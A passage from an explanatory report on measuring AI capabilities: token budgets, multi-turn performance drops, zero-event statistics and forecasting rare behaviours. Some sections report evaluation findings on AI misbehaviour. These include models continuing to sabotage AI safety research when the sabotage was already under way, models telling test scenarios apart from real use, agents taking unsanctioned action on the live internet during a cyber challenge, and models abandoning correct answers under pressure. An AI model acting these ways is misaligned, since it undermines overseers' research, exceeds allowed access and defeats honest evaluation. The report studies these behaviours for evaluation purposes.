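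The July analysis also reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software tasks and 22% on mathematics and academic questions, though the limit for some of the latter was 5 million. AISI doesn't state whether these are relative gains or percentage points. If they come from the June experiment, the 22% must be relative, because neither the mathematics nor the academic benchmark gained more than 12 points on average over that range. FrontierMath's average rose 11.7 points, from about 51% to 62.5%, which is a relative gain of 23%. The software figure is presumably relative too.

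To relate token budgets to human time, AISI took 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks and found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. This number roughly followed a power law, growing in proportion to *T<sup>a</sup>*, where *T* is the time a skilled person needs and *a* is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

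AISI adds that a one-minute task uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These round figures are best read as a loose guide, because they rise faster than the power law, under which an hour-long task would use at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

A worked example can start from The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With *a* = 1, that is 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work.

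| Human time | Tokens needed | Limit of 2.5 million | Limit of 10 million | Limit of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.75 million | Can finish | Can finish | Can finish |
| 1 hour | 1.5 million | Can finish | Can finish | Can finish |
| 4 hours | 6 million | Cut off | Can finish | Can finish |
| 10 hours | 15 million | Cut off | Cut off | Can finish |
| 20 hours | 30 million | Cut off | Cut off | Can finish |

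A model that could do all five tasks would score 40% with the smallest limit, 60% with the middle one and 100% with the largest. Someone who saw only the first score might conclude that the model couldn't handle tasks longer than an hour, when in fact it had run out of tokens.

Real tasks often fall far from this line, and newer models can need far fewer tokens. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May 2026, reports results for the six longest tasks in AISI's short suite, which would each take a person at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It solved the sixth on every attempt only when AISI removed the limit.

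A token limit also changes estimates of a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the most capable models, AISI's estimate for cyber tasks rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizon is about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. A small fixed budget can therefore understate both how capable the newest models are and how fast models are improving.

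The 14-hour figure is uncertain. It exceeds the longest task in the suite, which takes 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. In May, AISI wrote that success rates without the 2.5-million limit were too high to calculate a time horizon.

The token budget also can't be the only limit on these models. Under the power law, 20 times as many tokens should be enough for tasks at least 20 times as long, but the estimated horizon grew only sevenfold.

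Token budgets may have to keep growing. In MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take a human engineer weeks. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, from August 2026, notes that some tests of the strongest models already need hundreds of millions of tokens.

### Where more steps add little

HealthBench is the clearest case in which a larger token budget didn't help. The models had no tools, and going beyond the usual budget gained them only about 0.5 points, even when they received a score for each answer. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and little when feedback is weak or absent. The evidence only partly supports this, because feedback made little difference on HealthBench, while scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 8.3 points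 with neither tools nor feedback. HealthBench may also depend more on what a model already knows, and the model that graded the answers was fairly inconsistent.

The study used one simple harness, so a different one might get better results with the same number of tokens. Its curves never fall, so they can't show harm from long runs. Long conversations with a user, for instance, can make a model's answers worse.

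Newer models don't improve on every task either. McFadyen and colleagues found that later models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks they analysed, solved them more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens on four. But AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. A tester who compares two generations on a single task therefore has a fair chance of picking a task where the newer model looks weaker.

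## Does a longer conversation with a user reveal more or less?

Extra steps usually help a model, as the gains on MINT showed, but extra messages from a user can help or hurt. Models often do much worse when a user gives them a task in pieces than when they get the same information in one message. But follow-up messages that respond to what a model wrote can reveal behavior that fixed questions don't reveal.

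### The same task in one message or several

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits each of about 600 tasks from existing benchmarks into pieces called shards. The first shard gives the general aim, and each later one adds a detail. In one mathematics problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The first shard contains only the question of how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. The hourly rate, the target and the melting rate each come in a separate message.

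The researchers compared three conditions:

- Original: the whole task in one message, as the benchmark worded it.
- Joined: all the shards in one message, as a list.
- Spread: no more than one shard per message.

The joined message is a control. It contains the same shards as the spread condition, so if a model does well on it and badly when the shards are spread out, the rewording can't be the cause of the difference.

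In the spread condition, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It saw all the shards and picked the one that best fitted the conversation, such as one that answered a question from the tested model. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out. The tested model could attempt an answer after every message, and only its best attempt counted, which gave this condition an advantage over the other two. The researchers checked 200 of these conversations by hand and judged about 98% valid.

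They tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each task in each condition. The table shows the average scores across models, calculated from the paper's results. Two models have no results for summaries.

| Task | Original | Joined | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Function calls | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
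| Mathematics | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Table captions | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summaries with citations | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

The function-call task is the closest to tool use. The model gets descriptions of the available functions and must write the calls that carry out a request, such as making a playlist with 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5. Joining the shards in one message barely changed the average score, but spreading them over several turns cut it by about 39 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8 to 36.3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 95.4 to 33.3. A tester who described the playlist bit by bit might have concluded that these models were bad at writing tool calls, when one complete message would have shown that they were good at it. The score measures only whether the calls match a reference answer, not how well a model uses the results.

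In Laban and colleagues' table, models did worse in 87 of 88 comparisons when the shards were spread out. The exception was Cohere's Command A, which went from 27.7 to 27.9 on captions, although Laban and colleagues write that every model did worse on every task.

### How large is the average drop?

The paper gives several figures for the average drop. The 39% in its abstract is relative, meaning that the models kept an average of 61% of their original score when the shards were spread out. The introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 percentage points, or 28% in relative terms. In the table above, the average score across all six tasks falls from about 66 to 39. That drop is also close to 25 points, but both scores are far lower than those in the introduction, so the 90% and 65% don't seem to describe the full set of results.

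The paper's opening figure originally showed the drop as 35%. That number may have come from the four tasks that a model either passes or fails, where the average falls by about 35 percentage points, from 84 to 49. The figure shows 39% in the version that Laban and colleagues published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. ICLR (2026) named the paper one of its outstanding papers.

### Aptitude and unreliability

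A lower average can mean that a model has become worse at a task or that its results have become more erratic. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues looked at the spread of scores across repeated attempts at the same task. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of those scores, roughly how well the model does in its best attempts. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the gap between good and bad attempts. They calculate both for each task and average over tasks.

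Here are three invented sets of scores, each from 11 attempts at one task. With 11 scores, the 90th percentile is the second highest and the 10th is the second lowest.

| Case | Scores | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 70, 80, 82, 84, 85, 86, 88, 88, 89, 90, 93 | 85 | 90 | 90 − 80 = 10 |
| Several messages, erratic | 15, 20, 35, 45, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85 | 55 | 80 | 80 − 20 = 60 |
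| Several messages, consistently worse | 48, 50, 52, 53, 54, 55, 56, 57, 58, 60, 62 | 55 | 60 | 60 − 50 = 10 |

The average score falls by 30 points in both longer conversations. In one, the model's performance is erratic: it can still do nearly as well as before, but a tester who tries it once could see a score of 20 or 80. In the other, even its best attempts are poor.

The real results were closer to the erratic case. Spreading out the shards lowered aptitude by 16% (15% in the 2026 version) and raised unreliability by 112%. Good and bad attempts at the same task ended about 50 points apart on average. Reliability, which the researchers define as 100 minus unreliability, therefore fell more than aptitude.

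These measures are crude for tasks with only two possible scores, 0 and 100. If a model passes between two and eight of ten attempts, both its aptitude and its unreliability are 100. If it drops from ten passes to three, its measured aptitude stays the same, so the drop looks more like unreliability than it might on a finer scale. But three passes still show that the model can do the task.

Reducing the randomness in a model's output doesn't make it reliable over several turns, because one different word early in a conversation can change the rest of it. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 when it received the original message whole, but stayed at about 30 when the message was split across several turns, even with the simulated user also at its lowest setting.

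### Why the models go wrong

Models often answer before they have all the details. In the snowball problem, a model given only Jay's hourly rate and the target could reasonably answer three hours. The correct answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour, leaving Jay a net gain of only 12 an hour. When the user mentions the melting, the model needs to revise its answer, but models often keep the earlier one.

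In the Python and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9 when a model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Some tasks may prompt earlier answers than others, so this comparison doesn't prove that waiting helps. Answers also tended to get longer with each attempt. On most of the tasks where Laban and colleagues measured length, the final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to a single message.

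In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a task into just two messages was enough to cause the drop. But it didn't occur when the same two models translated a document a few sentences at a time, probably because new sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones. Longer conversations therefore seem to hurt most when a later message can change the whole answer.

Repeating the details helps only partly. When the simulated user ended the conversation by restating everything, GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it saw only a single message containing all the details. Laban and colleagues therefore recommend that users who are getting poor results start a new conversation with all their requirements in one message.

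### Do models misread what the user wants?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models keep their ability but misread the user's intent. Developers train models to be helpful, so a model responds to a vague request by guessing what a typical user would want. The simulated user then supplies another detail without ever saying that the guess is wrong, and the model may take this as approval. The instructions for one such simulated user, printed in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), describe the user as "inherently lazy" and tell it not to be proactive.

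The simulation may exaggerate the drop, because many real users would object to a wrong answer. It may also understate the drop, because the simulated user eventually supplies every detail. In a study that Laban and colleagues cite, people who had to convey a complete set of instructions through a chat included everything only 34% of the time.

To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues had another model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, then gave that request to the model being tested. The rewriting model followed guidelines drawn from a few earlier failures and the single messages that had worked for the same tasks. The table shows the average over the four pass-or-fail tasks and the result for the function-call task on its own.

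| Model | Four tasks: original | Spread | Rewritten | Function calls: original | Spread | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 93.7 | 45.5 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 90.2 | 35.6 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 92.2 | 42.3 | 88.0 |

The paper lists GPT-5.2's original average as 92.7, but the model's four scores average 91.1. Rewriting recovered 57% to 62% of the overall loss and 74% to 92% of the loss on function calls.

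This is good evidence that the models could do much of the work they had failed at. It's weaker evidence about the cause, because rewriting both makes the request clear and removes the model's earlier answers from what it reads. When Laban and colleagues' simulated user restated everything at the end, the request was clear but the old answers were still there, and GPT-4o recovered only about half of its loss. Some of the loss therefore probably comes from the earlier answers.

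Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models and better training can't close the gap, because the conversation lacks information that the model needs. That can be true of real conversations, but by the end of these simulated ones, the model has been given every detail.

### Training that closes most of the gap

Training has closed most of the gap in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They first trained each model on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing details. They then trained it to respond at the end of a spread-out conversation as its original version had responded when the messages were joined into one. No stronger model provided the answers.

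On math problems spread over several messages, the trained models scored 92% to 100% as high as the original models did when the problem was joined into one message. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 44.7% to 71.7% on the spread-out problems, compared with its original 71.5% on the joined message. After a little extra training on function calls, its score on spread-out function-call tasks rose from 45.0% to 84.9%, compared with 89.6% on the joined message.

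The 92% to 100% range applies only to mathematics. On function calls, two models exceeded their original joined scores, but Chen and colleagues attribute this to the extra training, which fixed formatting errors that had made the checker reject some correct answers. The smallest model also lost 7.6 points on joined mathematics problems.

The models could already solve these problems from one message, so their failure in longer conversations came mostly from how they tended to behave rather than from a lack of ability. Chen and colleagues also tried telling the models to wait until they had all the information, but this helped little or made things worse.

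### Newer models and other comparisons

Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, published in February 2026, the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Liu and colleagues found a larger drop for GPT-5.2, about 47%, on a narrower set of tasks. No published study appears to have repeated the comparison on the strongest models of late 2026.

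Other studies show that newer models can still lose track of changes. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a user revised a price several times and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an old one, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 tracked updates more consistently. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) finds that frontier models sometimes treat things a user mentioned earlier as if they still applied.

The size of the drop also depends on the baseline. *SCB* (2026) ran a similar test on models that listen and speak. GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% on the original message, 81.6% on the joined message and 76.6% when the information was spread out. Gemini 2.5 Flash's native audio model had the best score on the original message, 85.0%, but fell to 55.0% when the information was spread out. A tester who used only the original message would have preferred Gemini to GPT-4o, even though Gemini did worse in conversation.

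### When follow-up messages reveal more

In all these experiments, the task stayed the same and the user only delivered it more slowly. A tester can also use follow-up messages to probe for a particular behavior, choosing each one based on what the model has written so far. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared this adaptive questioning with fixed tests. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write the user's messages and rewarded it when the tested model showed the target behavior.

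The study looked for three kinds of failure in five open models. The table gives the share of tests that found each kind, averaged over the models.

| Failure | Fixed tests | Questioner before training | Trained, one message | Trained, two messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when the user disputes it | 4% | 2% | 42% | 39% |
| Ignoring a preference the user stated earlier | 25% | 8% | 15% | 19% |
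| Producing a specified harmful text | not tested | 4% | 77% | 35% |

The paper's headline averages of 45%, 19% and 77% are slightly more favourable because they use whichever number of messages worked better for each model.

The trained questioner needed a few thousand queries to the tested model, far more than a fixed test needs. Huang and colleagues also trained questioners on 140,000 ordinary conversations instead of on feedback from the questioners' own questions. These questioners needed 10 to 100 times as much data, and their average success rate was at most 15% for each of the three failures.

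Adaptive questioning wasn't always better than the fixed tests, which found more ignored preferences on average, mainly in three of the five models. But on the two largest models, the fixed tests succeeded only 5% of the time, compared with 13% and 16% for two adaptive messages. These rates are rough because there were only 20 test cases for this failure.

Most of the improvement came from feedback rather than from a longer conversation. A second message lowered the average success rate for two of the three failures, although it also revealed some cases that the first had not. In a separate experiment that tested one model, the success rate fell as the number of messages from the questioner rose from one to three.

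Huang and colleagues didn't study tool use, so their rates may not apply to it. But if models give up correct answers under pressure, as in the first failure, a model asked whether it really ran some code or used another tool may also take back a true statement that it did. The 42% comes from messages written to provoke this failure, so ordinary doubts would probably cause it less often.

### Why usage logs can't separate length from difficulty

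In records of ordinary use, longer conversations seem to fail more often. For *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) collected 194 ChatGPT conversations from 25 college students, who also reported what they had wanted and how it went. The students reported failure in 30.0% of conversations with follow-up messages and 12.0% of those without. Failed conversations averaged 6.1 user messages, compared with 3.1 for successful ones.

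These figures don't show that the extra messages caused the failures. Users may write again because the first answer was wrong, so failure can make a conversation longer. Difficult tasks can also cause both failures and extra messages. Students sent follow-ups in 80.0% of coding conversations and reported failure in 32.0%, compared with 30.8% and 15.4% for brainstorming. Planning was an exception, with follow-ups in 69.2% of conversations but failure in only 11.5%. The students also chose which conversations to report, so the sample may not represent their ordinary use.

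A simple calculation shows how difficulty alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose hard tasks fail 36% of the time and easy ones 6%, however many messages the user sends. If hard tasks make up 80% of the conversations with follow-ups and 20% of the others, the failure rates are:

- With follow-ups: 0.8 × 36% + 0.2 × 6% = 30%
- Without follow-ups: 0.2 × 36% + 0.8 × 6% = 12%

These match the students' reports exactly, even though the number of messages has no effect in the example. To measure the effect of length, researchers have to give a model the same task in short and long conversations, as Laban and colleagues did.

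## How strong is the evidence when no tool use appears?

Suppose a tester sends a model a prompt and finds no tool call in the response. The more likely the prompt was to produce a call from a model that can make one, the more this result should lower the tester's confidence that the model can. If the model wouldn't have made a call for this prompt even if it could, the result is no evidence either way.

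### Five conditions for seeing a tool call

A tester sees tool use only if five things happen. Each has a probability, given that the ones before it happened:

- *c*: the harness has a working connection to the tool and describes it to the model.
- *d*: the model decides to call the tool.
- *v*: the call is valid.
- *e*: the harness executes the call.
- *r*: the tester records it.

The probability of seeing tool use is the product *c* × *d* × *v* × *e* × *r*. If we invent values of 0.9, 0.3, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.8 for these factors, the product is about 0.19. A model that can use the tool would then show no tool use in about 81% of replies, even though four of the five factors are at least 0.8.

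If any factor is zero, the product is zero. On the WildChat site, *c* was zero because the developers had connected no tools. In many of Gurram's runs, *e* was zero because the harness never ran the model's call. For a chat user whose application hides tool calls, *r* may be close to zero. In these cases, a model that is excellent at using tools looks the same as one that can't use them, so seeing no tool use is not evidence of whether the model can use tools.

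The other two factors depend mostly on the model. If *d* is zero, the model never chooses to call the tool on that kind of prompt, but it may still be able to use the tool when told to.

### How much one silent reply changes the odds

Call a reply "silent" if the tester records no tool call. To update a belief about the model, the tester multiplies the odds that it is capable by a likelihood ratio:

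odds after = odds before × P(silent, if capable) / P(silent, if not capable)

A model that can't write a valid call has *v* = 0, so its replies are always silent and the bottom of the fraction is 1. If a capable model shows tool use with probability *q*, the top is 1 − *q*. Each silent reply therefore multiplies the odds by 1 − *q*, and *n* independent silent replies multiply them by (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

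Suppose a capable model would call a tool in 10% of such prompts, and the tester initially thinks the model is as likely to be capable as not. One reply without a tool call lowers the odds that it is capable from 1 to 0.9, or a 47% chance. After 20 such replies, the odds are 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.12, which is about an 11% chance. The table gives the chance for other values of *q*, also starting from 50%.

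| Chance of seeing tool use from a capable model (*q*) | After 1 silent reply | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no tool connected) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 49.7% | 48.7% | 45% |
| 10% | 47% | 37% | 11% |
| 50% | 33% | 3% | below 0.001% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.001% | practically zero |

When a model replies without using a tool, that single reply is strong evidence of inability only if a capable model would almost certainly have used the tool. If no tool is connected, sending more prompts doesn't change the odds that the model can use one.

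The strength of the conclusion also depends on how confident the tester was beforehand. A tester who starts out 95% sure that a model can use tools, perhaps because its developer documents the feature, should still be about 70% sure after 20 replies without tool use if *q* = 10%.

These calculations assume that the replies are independent, which often isn't true because a single cause can prevent tool use in all of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the chat program has no tool connected, whatever the model can do. The chance that a capable model gives 20 replies without tool use is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.12, or about 0.30, and the tester should put the chance that the model is capable at 23% instead of 11%. Checking the connection once would tell the tester more than sending another hundred prompts, because a missing connection would explain any number of replies without tool use. Even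 after thousands of them, the chance that the model is capable would still be about 17%.

A valid tool call is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. A model that can't write a valid call will never produce one, so a single valid call in the harness log proves that the model can. A tester who judges only by the model's answers doesn't have this proof, because a model that can't use the tool may still report made-up results.

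### An upper bound after zero calls

The likelihood ratio requires a guess about *q*. A tester can avoid guessing by estimating how often the model might call the tool, given that it never did so in *n* prompts.

If the model calls the tool with probability *p* on each prompt, independently, the chance of no calls in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The larger *p* is, the less likely this becomes. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance has dropped to 5%:

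(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Prompts, all silent | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | useless (300%) |
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
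| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

After a single silent reply, the tester can rule out only rates above 95%.

The rule of three is well known in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it for series of more than 30 patients. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback note that the standard formula for a confidence interval fails when the count is zero, while the rule of three is very accurate for large *n*.

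The bound means that if the true rate were any higher, a series with no tool calls would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound. The bound is based only on the count in this series, so it leaves out any other evidence. If the same model had called the tool on 3 of 10 similar prompts the week before, the tester should add those to the 20 prompts without a call, which gives 3 calls in 30 prompts, or 10%.

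More importantly, the bound applies only to how often the model chooses to call the tool on prompts like those in the sample, not to whether it can. Mistral's model never chose to search in Wu and colleagues' 500 requests, which puts an upper bound of 0.6% on how often it chooses to search on such requests, but it searched well when required to.

In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, AISI used four Claude models as research agents in 297 scenarios and found no case in which a model spontaneously sabotaged the research. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the upper bound on each model's sabotage rate is 1.0%.

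In a second test, AISI gave the models a work history in which sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. These rates don't contradict the 1.0% bound, because the prompts were different. AISI also found that all four models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked, so even the 297 scenarios may not represent how the models behave in practice. OpenAI similarly cautioned in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

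### Repeating one prompt is not sampling many

A tester can send 100 different prompts or the same prompt 100 times. Both give *n* = 100 in the formula, but the first estimates how often the model uses tools across prompts like those sampled, while the second estimates how often it does so on that one prompt.

A model might always call a tool on one type of prompt, which makes up 10% of what users send, and never call it otherwise. A tester who picks one user prompt at random and repeats it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no calls. If the tester instead picks 100 different user prompts at random, that chance is about 0.003%. Repeating one prompt gives a good estimate of how often the model calls the tool on that prompt, but almost no information about other prompts.

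Repeating the prompt is still useful because a model can respond differently each time. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sampled each safety-test prompt 100 times at each of three temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). The model failed in about 5.5% of outputs at temperature 0, where many people expect identical outputs, and in 7.6% at temperature 1. If every output had a 5.5% chance of failing, a tester who took three samples would miss the problem 84% of the time.

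In a second phase, Broadwater took 100 samples per prompt at temperature 0 but only 20 at temperature 0.8, reasoning that failures appear more readily when outputs are more random. In the first phase, however, the failure rate rose by only about two percentage points with temperature, which hardly justifies such a large cut. Zero failures in 20 samples is consistent with a failure rate of up to 13.9% for that prompt, compared with 3.0% for zero failures in 100 samples.

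In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests and took 10,000 random samples for each. For comparison, they also took one output in which the model always chose the most likely next token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in the single output | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
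|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For many requests, the single output therefore did not show a behavior that was rare but possible. The figures in the right-hand column may be too high, though, because another model judged the outputs. If that judge wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer even if the tested model never gave one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

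Their most relevant result for single-prompt tests is that rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They had Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewrites. Someone who repeated the original 300 times would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers and calculated an upper bound of 1.0%, which is correct for the original wording but far too low for that rewrite.

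Angell and colleagues didn't test tool calls, but the wording of a prompt can also strongly affect whether a model uses a tool. A tester who wants to know how a model handles ordinary requests therefore needs many different prompts, ideally drawn from real user requests.

### A real rate: 10 of 122 runs

The same formula shows how easily a small test can miss what a larger one found. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of those runs, or 8.2%.

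At a rate of 8.2% per run, the probability that the behavior would not appear in any of five runs is (1 − 0.082)<sup>5</sup>, or about 65%. A tester would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Five runs of the challenge with nothing unusual would therefore not have been a good reason to call the models safe.

The 8.2% combines models that behaved very differently. Only one affected run involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine involved Claude Mythos 5.

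| Models | Affected runs | Rate | Chance that five runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 65% | about 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 31% | about 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 87% | about 104 |
| Other five | 0 of 44 | upper bound 6.6% | | |

The other five models averaged only about nine runs each. Nine runs without the behavior are compatible with a rate of up to 28%, so these results can't show that any one of the five was less prone to it than Mythos 5. A model with Mythos 5's rate would have had about a 12% chance of not showing the behavior in nine runs.

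All these figures are rough. Even if the 122 runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would be about 4.5% to 14.4%. They weren't fully independent, because some agents reused things that earlier ones had left behind. AISI had also opened internet access, switched off some safety filters and, in a number of runs, set up the task incorrectly, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

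The count also depended on a search that began when a security alert led AISI to one run. Staff then searched the records of all 122 runs with software and by hand. AISI is now checking its past tests for similar behavior it may have missed. The factor *r* may have been low in those tests, which would make their clean results weaker evidence than they seemed.

### Forecasting behavior that a small sample misses

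The zero-event bound treats all replies without tool use alike, but a model may have come much closer to using a tool on some prompts than on others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences to predict what will happen over many more prompts than it tests.

They start with each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one output for that prompt shows the behavior. Most of the risk comes from the few prompts where this chance is highest. The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. They then take the ten highest scores in the sample and fit a straight line:

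ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Here *S*(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. The worst prompt in a group of *n* should have roughly the score ψ at which *S*(ψ) = 1/*n*, so its expected score is −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*. Because *a* is negative, this score rises as *n* grows, and we can extend the line to groups much larger than the sample.

In practice, each tenfold increase in prompts divides −log *p* by a constant factor. The invented example below uses a factor of two, so −log *p* halves from one row to the next.

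| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability expected | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10<sup>−8</sup> | measured |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>−4</sup> | measured |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>−2</sup> | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10<sup>−1</sup> | forecast |

A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly not see the behavior. But among 100,000 prompts, at least one is forecast to produce it about 10% of the times that prompt is sent.

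Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the top ten.

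The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The method also depends on strong assumptions. Future prompts must come from the same distribution as the sample, which fails if users change what they ask or attackers adapt. The highest scores must follow a particular statistical pattern, and a sample may be too small to show it. A line fitted to only ten points can shift a lot between samples. The largest extrapolation the researchers tested was about a thousandfold, while a popular model answers billions of prompts.

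In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one exact sentence, because they could read it directly from the model's word probabilities. This measure misses answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete answers and counted those containing a key term. In 75% of cases there, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

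Angell and colleagues address this weakness with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the copy, and weight each output by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the copy. Suppose the original produces a certain answer once in 10,000 samples and the copy produces it once in 10. Each appearance then has a weight of 1/1,000. In 500 samples from the copy, the answer should appear about 50 times, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original would probably not include the answer. In their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition. However, it requires access to the model's weights.

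Angell and colleagues then used these estimates to forecast risk on new prompts. If a share *F* of prompts has a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* prompts exceeds it is 1 − *F*<sup>*n*</sup>. With *F* at 99.9% and 1,000 prompts, that chance is 63%. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues used. Angell and colleagues randomly split 7,725 rewritten requests, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it. The second group was only about twice as large as the first and would have contained other rewrites of many of the same requests.

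Neither team studied tool use, but a tester who can see a model's token probabilities could try the same approach with the marker that opens a tool call. In most of the replies without a tool call in the Toolformer experiments, the model came close to making one by this measure. A tester who only counted tool calls could not have known this.

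## Can testing ever show that a model lacks the ability?

Better elicitation makes a failed test more informative, because it gives a capable model a better chance of passing. Researchers disagree about whether any amount of elicitation can show that a model lacks an ability. The dispute grew out of tests for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack, where a developer may want to release a model on the grounds that it lacks them. The same reasoning applies to using tools.

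### The case against upper bounds

When a model completes a task, the result sets a lower bound on what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that failures can't set an upper bound. Their argument goes roughly like this:

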